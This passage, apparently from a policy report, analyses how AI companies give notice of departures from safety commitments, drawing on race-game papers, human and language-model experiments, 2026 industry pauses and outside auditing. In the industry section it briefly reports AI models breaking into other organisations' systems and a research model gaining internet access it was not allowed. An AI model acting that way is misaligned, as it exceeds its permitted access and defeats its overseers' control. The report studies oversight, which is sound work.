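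Aster's sum falls in the middle region, where restraint is worth having but may not last. We can predict Birch's response there only if we know what each company expects of the other. The paper describes two patterns of behaviour that can support pacing, and companies respond to a departure very differently under each.

In one pattern, the firms respond only to their current positions. If one gets slightly ahead, it waits while the other catches up at full speed, and then both pace again. This works only if they haven't gone too far above the safety threshold. With the figures above and h at 0.4, the limit for two tied firms under the paper's formulas is about three months of joint racing. If they have raced for less time than that, both do better to pause until safety research catches up, which takes five months at most. If they have raced for longer, pausing would leave them with dangerous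 models and flat profits for so long that they prefer to keep racing.

In the other pattern, any departure starts a permanent race. If the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But rivals who follow this pattern punish a short, announced departure as severely as a long, secret one. A company that wants rivals to forgive a disclosed departure needs them to expect the first pattern. A firm end date should help, because rivals can then see that the company plans to stop and wait.

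### What happens when progress is hidden

So far, each firm could see exactly how capable the other was. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed period before release, and that rivals see nothing until then. Profits and danger also begin only at release.

If Aster races in secret for a year while Birch paces at 0.4, Aster gets 0.6 units ahead, which is more than seven months' work at full speed. Birch can start racing when it finds out, but it never closes the gap because both firms then advance at the same speed. The longer Birch takes to find out, the larger this permanent lead and the greater the temptation to cheat.

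The table applies the paper's formulas to the same figures, with a year as the unit of time.

| Risk while racing, h | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 3.33 | Racing | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 2.00 | Racing and pacing | About 11 months |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.67 | Racing and pacing | About 28 months |
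| 0.7 | 2.50 | 1.25 | Pacing | No limit |

With a lag, pacing is not certain even at 0.7, because joint racing becomes an equilibrium at every level of risk. This result relies on the looser test that the paper uses for hidden progress.

Slow-spreading news causes similar problems in simpler games. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) models two players who meet in many places, where a warning about cheating takes time to travel. It shows that longer delays leave less time for punishment, until full cooperation may become impossible.

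These results support telling rivals early what a company has already built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, could track a firm's internal progress and so shorten the lag.

The paper's results don't prove that advance notice of a departure works. The lag in the paper measures how long a firm can hide progress it has already made, whereas a notice period starts when a company announces something it has yet to do. Firms in the paper's game can't announce plans, and they react as soon as they see a rival's progress, while Birch needs six weeks. A slow reaction probably does the same damage as a late discovery, since Aster benefits equally whether its rival is unaware or unprepared. If so, notice helps by letting rivals prepare sooner. That argument is based on Aster's calculation, and the paper does not test it.

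A company can also make one of the two kinds of disclosure without the other. Larkfield could give perfect notice of its shortened test while secretly training a far more capable model. Its rivals would know about the small departure but not about the model, which would matter more to them. A notice rule for testing therefore can't replace disclosure of internal capabilities.

### What Birch may do with the notice

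Aster's notice could reassure Birch. If Aster always announces its departures, Birch knows that the tests are still running whenever there is no notice, and doesn't have to act on rumours. The notice may also show that the departure is smaller than Birch feared.

Overestimating a rival can do harm. The American government pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

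But accurate information can also alarm rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical treatment of an AI race, models teams that can trade safety for speed. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead over the second team divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of one. Enmity is one if a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. At that level of enmity, with capability measured from zero to one, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 takes enough care for a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, but one that is ahead by 0.1 takes only enough for a 10% chance.

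In that game, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so a weaker team sometimes wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, the benefit of discovering that teams are far apart outweighs the harm of discovering that they are close.

Aster can't control how close Birch is, but it can avoid boasting in its notice about how its new model compares with Birch's.

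Aster's calculation depends on Birch *matching*, which means cutting its own tests too. The threat of matching protects the public only as long as it deters Aster, because carrying it out leaves the public with two untested models.

Birch doesn't have to match everything, though. In the forgiving pattern above, the firm that has fallen behind catches up and then returns to pacing. Birch could likewise announce a shorter test for one release, with the same end date as Aster's, and keep its other safeguards. This would reduce Aster's advantage without ending restraint altogether.

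A laggard may also hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, predicts that a laggard won't use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if it isn't very capable or the two are only moderately hostile. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human players, links falling behind to unsafe choices.

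*Pre-emption* is worse for Aster than matching. Suppose Birch needs only two weeks to react and Aster gives four weeks' notice. Birch can then release its untested model two weeks before Aster does, so the notice that was meant to discourage Aster's departure has brought Birch's forward. If Aster loses as much from being a week behind as it would gain from being a week ahead, it loses 20 on top of the 50 from the end of restraint.

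Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, thinks this fear will dominate the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. In Tan's game, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would ruin winner and loser alike. Waiting doesn't protect a firm, because its rival may cause the catastrophe instead. The harm is the same whoever deploys first, so it cancels out when a firm chooses between deploying and waiting. Firms therefore rush to deploy even when they expect to end up worse off, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe wouldn't deter them.

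This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, whose game favours pacing when danger is greater. The two papers differ on whether a firm that slows down makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, danger falls when the leader slows and the other firm doesn't overtake it, whereas in Tan's, a rival is already accelerating and will take the prize if the firm waits. To predict what Birch will do, it therefore helps to ask whether Birch still believes its own restraint would prevent anything. A notice that reads "we are releasing this whatever happens" could destroy that belief. Marginal-risk clauses similarly assume that holding back is pointless if a rival has already created the danger.

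Tan's assumptions fit some departures better than others. Coming second with a system that automates AI research might be ruinous, but Birch can still sell a well-tested office assistant a month after a rival releases one. We should expect pre-emption mainly where companies believe that a short lead could become permanent.

Even a mild fear of coming second can reduce testing. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) concerns two players who can each investigate a risky action before taking it. It finds that fairly optimistic players investigate less and act sooner when they could lose by moving second. Birch might therefore cut its own tests short after reading Aster's notice, even if its managers never decide to retaliate.

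A drafter can make pre-emption harder. If Birch has promised the same four weeks' notice as Aster, and keeps to it, it can't respond until four weeks after its own announcement, so it can follow Aster very closely but not overtake it. If Birch has made no such promise, Aster's notice should be no longer than Birch's likely reaction time, which was six weeks in the original calculation. Six weeks' notice would remove Aster's lead, and anything longer would let Birch go first.

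### Getting back to restraint

Suppose both companies have now dropped their tests and would like to resume them. Each would prefer the other to go first.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies a starker version of this problem. Two firms decide when to stop development for good, and each learns of the other's decision to stop only after a delay. If they could see each other's decisions immediately and knew that both were rational, neither would go beyond a certain level of risk, because a firm that stopped at that level would know that its rival would see this and stop too. But if the delay is long enough, the firm that stops first falls behind for too long before its rival responds, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

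When firms distrust each other, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make the outcome worse. In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If it arrives a little faster, a firm loses little by waiting for proof, so each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and neither stops. Only when the average delay falls to about 0.56 units is a firm better off stopping first. At average delays between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

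A testing policy is less extreme, because companies can resume and abandon tests as often as they like, but the lesson about trust probably still applies. If Aster and Birch agree to restore their tests on 1 June, a monitor that reports within a few weeks might encourage each company to wait for the report on the other before restarting. Someone who improves monitoring should also make it safer to go first, for example by having both companies book their testers in advance and pay a deposit they lose if they cancel.

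### More rivals, doubtful signals and reputation

The racing and pacing game has only two firms, which see each other's released capabilities perfectly and never deal with anyone else. Each of these simplifications affects how useful the game is to a drafter.

Adding competitors beyond two usually makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from two in three with two teams to five in six with five, assuming maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between zero and one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a different model, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed.

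Fudenberg and Koh explain in their July paper that their upper limit on the race also holds for more than two firms if every firm can see the others stop and stopping is permanent. Each firm that stops knows that the next will see it, and so on down to the last. This reasoning depends on every firm being visible, so a single developer that hides its work could undermine it.

A third player can also change who benefits from an announcement. In *When showing your hand pays off*, Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) studied contests in which one player may publicly commit forces to a battlefield, and the opponent then matches them or withdraws. The weaker player never gains by announcing in a two-player contest, but when two players separately face a common opponent, one of them sometimes does. So Aster's incentive to be open may depend on who else is in the market, and a drafter can't assume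 that self-interest will lead companies to give notice.

Birch may notice that Aster has released a model surprisingly early. Aster may have skipped its tests, or it may have started them sooner. If Birch reacts at once, it may end a useful arrangement over a misunderstanding. If Birch waits for proof and Aster did skip its tests, Aster gains another 10 for each week that Birch waits.

Theory offers some support for patience. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites a proof by Fudenberg and two other economists that players who see each other's moves late can still cooperate if they wait long enough before responding. But the same paper reports that slower reactions tend to reduce cooperation. A dated notice makes it easier for Birch to choose when to respond, because it no longer has to decide whether it has seen a departure. Without a notice, Birch could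 publicly ask Aster for an explanation and set a short deadline for a reply before changing its own policy.

The racing and pacing game leaves out reputation, because its firms have no customers, recruits or regulators. A real company that hides a departure may find that nobody believes its next safety report. This adds to the expected penalty for concealment, and might even make up most of the 80 for a company that depends on trust. A company that announces a departure and returns on the promised day earns trust, which gives rivals more reason to respond calmly to its next notice. But reputation matters only to a company that expects to need it. If Aster's managers think the next model will put them permanently ahead, they may not care much what Birch thinks of them afterwards.

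The figures in Aster's sum will also change over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's illustrative figures, a follower that begins six months behind needs 12 months to catch the leader if it resumes at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumes after two years. After about 19 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and deterring a secret advance then takes more monitoring than the countries are willing to pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation possible until about month 32.

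Gan's players are governments, and companies have different stakes, but faster progress would change Aster's calculation too. If a week's lead rose in value from 10 to 30, Aster would net 10 by departing after four weeks' notice, rather than lose 30, and would net 250 by concealing the departure. A company that sets a notice period should therefore also set a date for recalculating it, and the penalty for skipping notice will need to rise as leads become more valuable.

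## What rivals have done, in experiments and in the industry

In Aster's calculation, Birch takes six weeks to react and then ends the two companies' mutual restraint. Real competitors may be more forgiving than Birch, or more easily alarmed. Two experiments from 2026 put people and language models into a simple AI race and recorded how they responded to each other. Between September and December of that year, two of the largest AI companies publicly slowed some of their work, and their rivals had to decide whether to join them.

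### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired participants, who each played a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development and then learned the other's choice. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps.

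Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reused the game, gives the full payoffs. Against a Safe opponent, a player earned 1 point for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. Against an Unsafe opponent, the figures were 0.6 and 2. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

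Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race kept their points from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

Before running the experiment, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people facing 60%.

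The scoring may partly explain this. If two players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, they tie and each ends with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead, takes the whole prize and ends with about 110 points. The chance of losing those points is a ninth of the maximum risk, so the player's average score is about 99 points when the maximum is 90%, and about 103 when it is 60%. Players who rarely chose Unsafe therefore had little reason to care which maximum applied, although players who chose it every round should have cared a great deal.

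The researchers looked for other patterns after the main predictions failed, so these findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. The analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people and excludes the first round.

The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next move. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of that player choosing Unsafe by 80 to 90%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent chose Safe.

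The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for first-round choices, and then only barely. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, players who were further ahead tended, if anything, to choose Unsafe slightly more often.

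People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it later, though this link was only marginal in the fullest analysis. Opening moves were not randomly assigned, so the people who opened with Unsafe may simply have been more aggressive. The link between a player's choice and the opponent's last move has a similar problem, because the opponent may have been retaliating for something the player did earlier.

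If people do copy each other this readily, a rival might respond to a short departure with a short one of its own, then resume testing when the first company did. That would help keep departures temporary, but it would also mean that one company's departure usually led others to depart too.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the human experiment, gave the game to seven model endpoints (specific models as served by their providers), in races of two to five players. Before interpreting any choices, the team used 41 short tests to check whether the models understood the rules, the payoffs, the state of the race and the final scoring. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a move was worth.

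The models played differently from one another. Even two that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. In the larger races, whether a trailing model took more risks depended on the model and on the character it was prompted to play, such as an executive who believed that rival firms do better through mutual restraint.

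Some later choices also changed when the researchers made small changes to the presentation but not the rules, by supplying correct arithmetic or giving the two moves different labels. They describe all their findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested. Larkfield should not ask a language model to play its competitors and treat the result as a forecast, because the result would partly depend on how Larkfield wrote the prompt.

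### How far the game resembles the industry

The human experiment is better evidence about rivals, but its players differ from AI companies in ways that affect a notice rule. They could not announce a move in advance, and each learned of every departure as soon as the round ended. The experiment therefore resembles a case in which both companies promise prompt disclosure and always keep that promise.

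The setback also fell only on the winner. When an AI company skips its tests, most of the harm may fall on customers and strangers rather than on the company, so real managers could be more reckless than the participants. But managers also answer to boards, employees and regulators, and will compete with the same rivals again next year, which gives them reasons for care that the participants lacked. The participants also could not choose to pause.

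An experiment could test the effect of notice by letting half the pairs announce an Unsafe move one round ahead. If their opponents then chose Unsafe first, that would be the pre-emption that worried Tan. If the announcements led players to change their minds, notice would be working as a deterrent. Neither experiment let players announce a move in advance, so we have to look at the companies to see how rivals react to a public announcement.

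### A slowdown that began before Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for slower AI development, on about 12 September 2026, going by the dates in *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' hostile account of Anthropic's announcements. Within two weeks, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. But OpenAI had already slowed down in the summer, so it may not have been following Amodei's advice.

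After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and announced it was holding back the largest training run it had ever planned. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety work.

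In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In August it paused some cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training, and it later restarted most of the training, according to Report's *OpenAI ən güclü süni intellekt modellərinin təlimini müvəqqəti dayandırıb* (2026).

Employees were also pressing both companies to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 people at frontier companies signed a letter about being able to pace development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. His warning and a colleague's reply drew more than 150 million views, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, pregătit să tragă frâna dezvoltării IA*.

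Altman's position had shifted by then. In June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 11 September, apparently a day before Amodei's essay came out, Siddiqui (2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, then publicly supported Amodei's call, according to УНІАН's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними*. УНІАН mentions no accompanying step by xAI. An endorsement requires almost nothing of a company, so it would be a mistake to count it as a matching step.

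### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that training run for good. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with most uses of them that involved tools. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming before ending the pause.

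OpenAI published its notice on 25 September. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as normal, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also warned that it might need to pause again as its models became more capable.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI said that it had used AI agents to attack its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring. If it did all this, it met both of its conditions.

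Rivals needed prompt news of the restart more than of the pause. Anthropic would have lost very little by learning five days late that OpenAI had become more careful. But if Anthropic had stopped its own training on 25 September to join the pause, then unless OpenAI told it earlier, it would have been pausing alone from 1 October and would have found out three weeks later. A company that hopes rivals will join its pause should therefore promise to announce the restart before it happens.

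Anthropic did not visibly join. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three days before OpenAI's notice, so the release is not evidence of how Anthropic responded to the notice.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay was meant mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than a hundred others.

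Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October before its shares went on sale. The company mentioned a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" and listed it among the risks to investors, because safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Amodei announced two other restrictions. Anthropic will not generally release new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. And for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants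 Congress to require every company to wait longer than 14 days.

| Measure | When it ends | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Neither the original start date nor the new one |
| Hold on general release | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse | Any release that breaks it |
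| 14-day wait | After 14 days for each model, but Amodei calls the rule an experiment | Nothing, unless someone inside reports it |

The January condition lets Anthropic extend the delay. Rivals cannot tell from it what progress would be enough, and Anthropic judges that for itself. Neither Daily Sabah nor WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports any promise to give notice before starting training or before shortening or dropping the 14-day wait. Amodei describes the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, so they are closer to public goals than to firm rules.

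If Anthropic started pretraining in mid-December, it would clearly have broken its six-week commitment, but nobody outside the company would see it, except perhaps an embedded evaluator. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A missed deadline for the 14-day wait would be even harder to detect, because Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work.

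Anthropic could fix much of this by also promising in its announcement to publish the start date of pretraining two weeks in advance, and to keep the 14-day rule for a fixed number of models before deciding whether the experiment had worked.

### How much six weeks costs, and how much it buys

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, six weeks would use up half its lead. WPXI cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have lost a year earlier.

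The public may gain much less than Anthropic gives up. A company can fall six weeks behind where it would have been while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would, particularly if its rivals don't wait.

Karnofsky described the same problem on a larger scale when he defended dropping the pause. One company can bear a delay on its own because it is short, but such a short delay achieves little unless others match it or Anthropic uses the weeks to make its model considerably safer.

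### What rivals matched

The clearest case of a rival matching a commitment involved outside scrutiny. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI then made the same commitment, though he thinks neither company has given evaluators everything it promised. Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI, but the White House accord recommended similar steps, so OpenAI had at least one other reason to act.

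OpenAI published an essay on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. In it, the company proposed shared limits on progress and promised to publish its scores over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Two long essays published on the same day are unlikely to be replies to each other. Both companies had spent months dealing with escaped agents, worried staff and questions from governments, and those pressures explain the timing better than imitation does.

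In the essay, OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but the passages reported there don't give a figure. The pause may have come at a fairly convenient time, because OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that the shortage led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September. Chips that are not training a model can sometimes serve customers, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it used its chips that way.

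OpenAI added that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, much as Aster's managers could not see how careful Birch was. Neither NDTV Profit nor The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), which summarises the essay in more detail, mentions a new delay at OpenAI or a waiting period like Anthropic's. OpenAI would have had only a few days to arrange either.

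Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker, a weak source that mostly reposts other outlets' material, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. One commentator contrasted Google's progress with Amodei's call for government intervention.

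The dates make it hard to argue that Google sped up its releases to take advantage of its rivals' restraint. All four releases came after OpenAI had resumed training and before Amodei announced the delay. Google could have read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus in late October, but it could hardly have planned, trained and tested a new frontier model in the three weeks that followed. The releases show only that Google did not slow its launches in those weeks.

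Anthropic's launches did not slow much either. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept selling their existing products, so customers had no reason to leave and rivals had no sudden opening. The autumn is therefore poor evidence of what happens when testing delays a launch that a hundred large customers are waiting for.

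Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is a closer comparison. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. By that account, rivals used the time to catch up. Amodei is the only source for the size of the loss, and he had an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

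### Why the share price is poor evidence

On 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9%, to $106.45. If investors were rewarding the company for slowing down, managers would lose less by keeping their safety commitments.

But the company had disclosed the training delay five weeks earlier, before its shares were listed, so investors who had read the prospectus learned little new about it on 30 November. Tech Trenches also notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of Amodei's essay. The price had risen by about 7% in the morning, and the gain had more than doubled by the close.

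At most, the rise suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. They might react differently to a delay that stopped Anthropic from selling something.

### Whether a rival has followed another company's departure

There seems to be no clear case yet of an AI company loosening its protections because a rival disclosed a departure. Such a case was unlikely in the autumn because Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly announcing extra precautions.

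Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 comes closest to being a response to a rival's announced departure. Anthropic complained about its competitors' speed in general, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* does not report that it cited a specific promise that a rival had said it would not keep.

Anthropic's announcement may then have led rivals to weaken their own commitments, as Mowshowitz and others feared. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause by July. OpenAI's later conduct is harder to explain this way. It stopped training twice between July and September, and in August it was rewriting its safety rules as part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At least at OpenAI, accidents seem to have influenced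 conduct more than a competitor's weaker promise did.

The lack of a clear case is little reassurance, because companies have announced few departures in a form that a rival could respond to, and a company that copied one would have good reason to keep quiet. Birch's managers would rather say that the science had changed than admit that they cut their tests because Aster had. Participants in the laboratory race readily copied Unsafe moves when they could see them.

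OpenAI's marginal-risk clause might eventually supply better evidence, because the company must publicly acknowledge any use of it. Other companies could disclose the same information by adding a line to their notices that states whether a competitor's conduct influenced the decision and, if so, which competitor and what it did. An evaluator with access to the meeting's minutes could check that statement.

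## Checking from outside whether a commitment is kept

A rule that companies must disclose departures from their commitments is only useful if somebody would notice when one of them didn't. Suppose ten developers each promise four weeks of outside testing before a release. Eight keep the promise, one cuts the testing to six days and publishes a notice, and one makes the same cut but says nothing. The public sees nine developers with clean records and one that has admitted a shortfall. Outsiders can't tell which of the nine broke its promise, so the only developer that loses trust is the one that disclosed its departure.

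Better checking also lowers the penalty needed to deter Aster from hiding a departure, which was worth 80 to it. The penalty has to exceed 800 if outsiders can prove one hidden departure in ten, but only 100 if they can prove eight in ten. The main penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment is lost trust, which a drafter can't increase at will, so it makes more sense to raise the chance of proof.

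Outsiders can read what a company publishes, review evidence that it gives them, work inside its offices, or hear from its employees.

### What public documents can settle

Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish something. Observers needed only a list of published frameworks to find that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had none. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* relied only on the company's successive policies. It is much harder to tell from public documents whether a company has kept a promise to do something internally.

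In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check both kinds. They broke the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children. For each indicator, they searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point if these showed that the company had done what it promised. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

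The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might say nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish evidence of what they had done. High scores also need careful reading, because the evidence was always the company's own account. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they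 did about each commitment and whether they would have done the same without signing.

### What a low score measures

In an assessment published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues instead graded the text of twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions.

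Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The scale is severe, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company copying the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practice would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Immature science can't explain much of this gap, because a company needs no new research to appoint an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

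Larkfield could get a bad mark for three reasons. It might have tested its model for six days instead of four weeks, which would be bad conduct. It might have run all four weeks but never published the testers' report. Or it might have promised only "appropriate" testing, so nobody could say whether six days was enough. A zero from Wang and colleagues can reflect bad conduct or a lack of published evidence. A low score from Stelling and colleagues reflects a weak or vague promise, and they warn that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Neither study measures how often companies break their commitments.

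Vague wording is the most basic of these problems, because even an evaluator with full access couldn't tell whether Larkfield had broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. A company can also improve its compliance record by promising less. And a good score doesn't mean that a promise will last. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause about two months after the assessment came out.

### Reviewing evidence that the company hands over

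An outside reviewer can ask for material that the public never sees. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company supplied internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. The following March, METR (2026) read the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions to the public version. Readers can then learn from METR whether the redactions were justified in its view, even though they can't see the removed text.

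A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but only summarized the results. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

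Reviews like these can show that the evidence doesn't support what a company has written. They are less likely to uncover a departure that the company hasn't mentioned, because the company chooses which documents the reviewers see. Larkfield could hand over flawless records of four weeks of testing on one model and never mention another model that it had hardly tested. Unless a law requires the audit, the company also decides whether to have one. It may also control what the reviewers can disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company received a private report and then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

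Testing the model itself has a different weakness. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, although OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for a living and wants deeper access, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still a good one for commitments, since many of them concern security, monitoring or pauses in training, and tests of a finished model can't show whether the company kept those.

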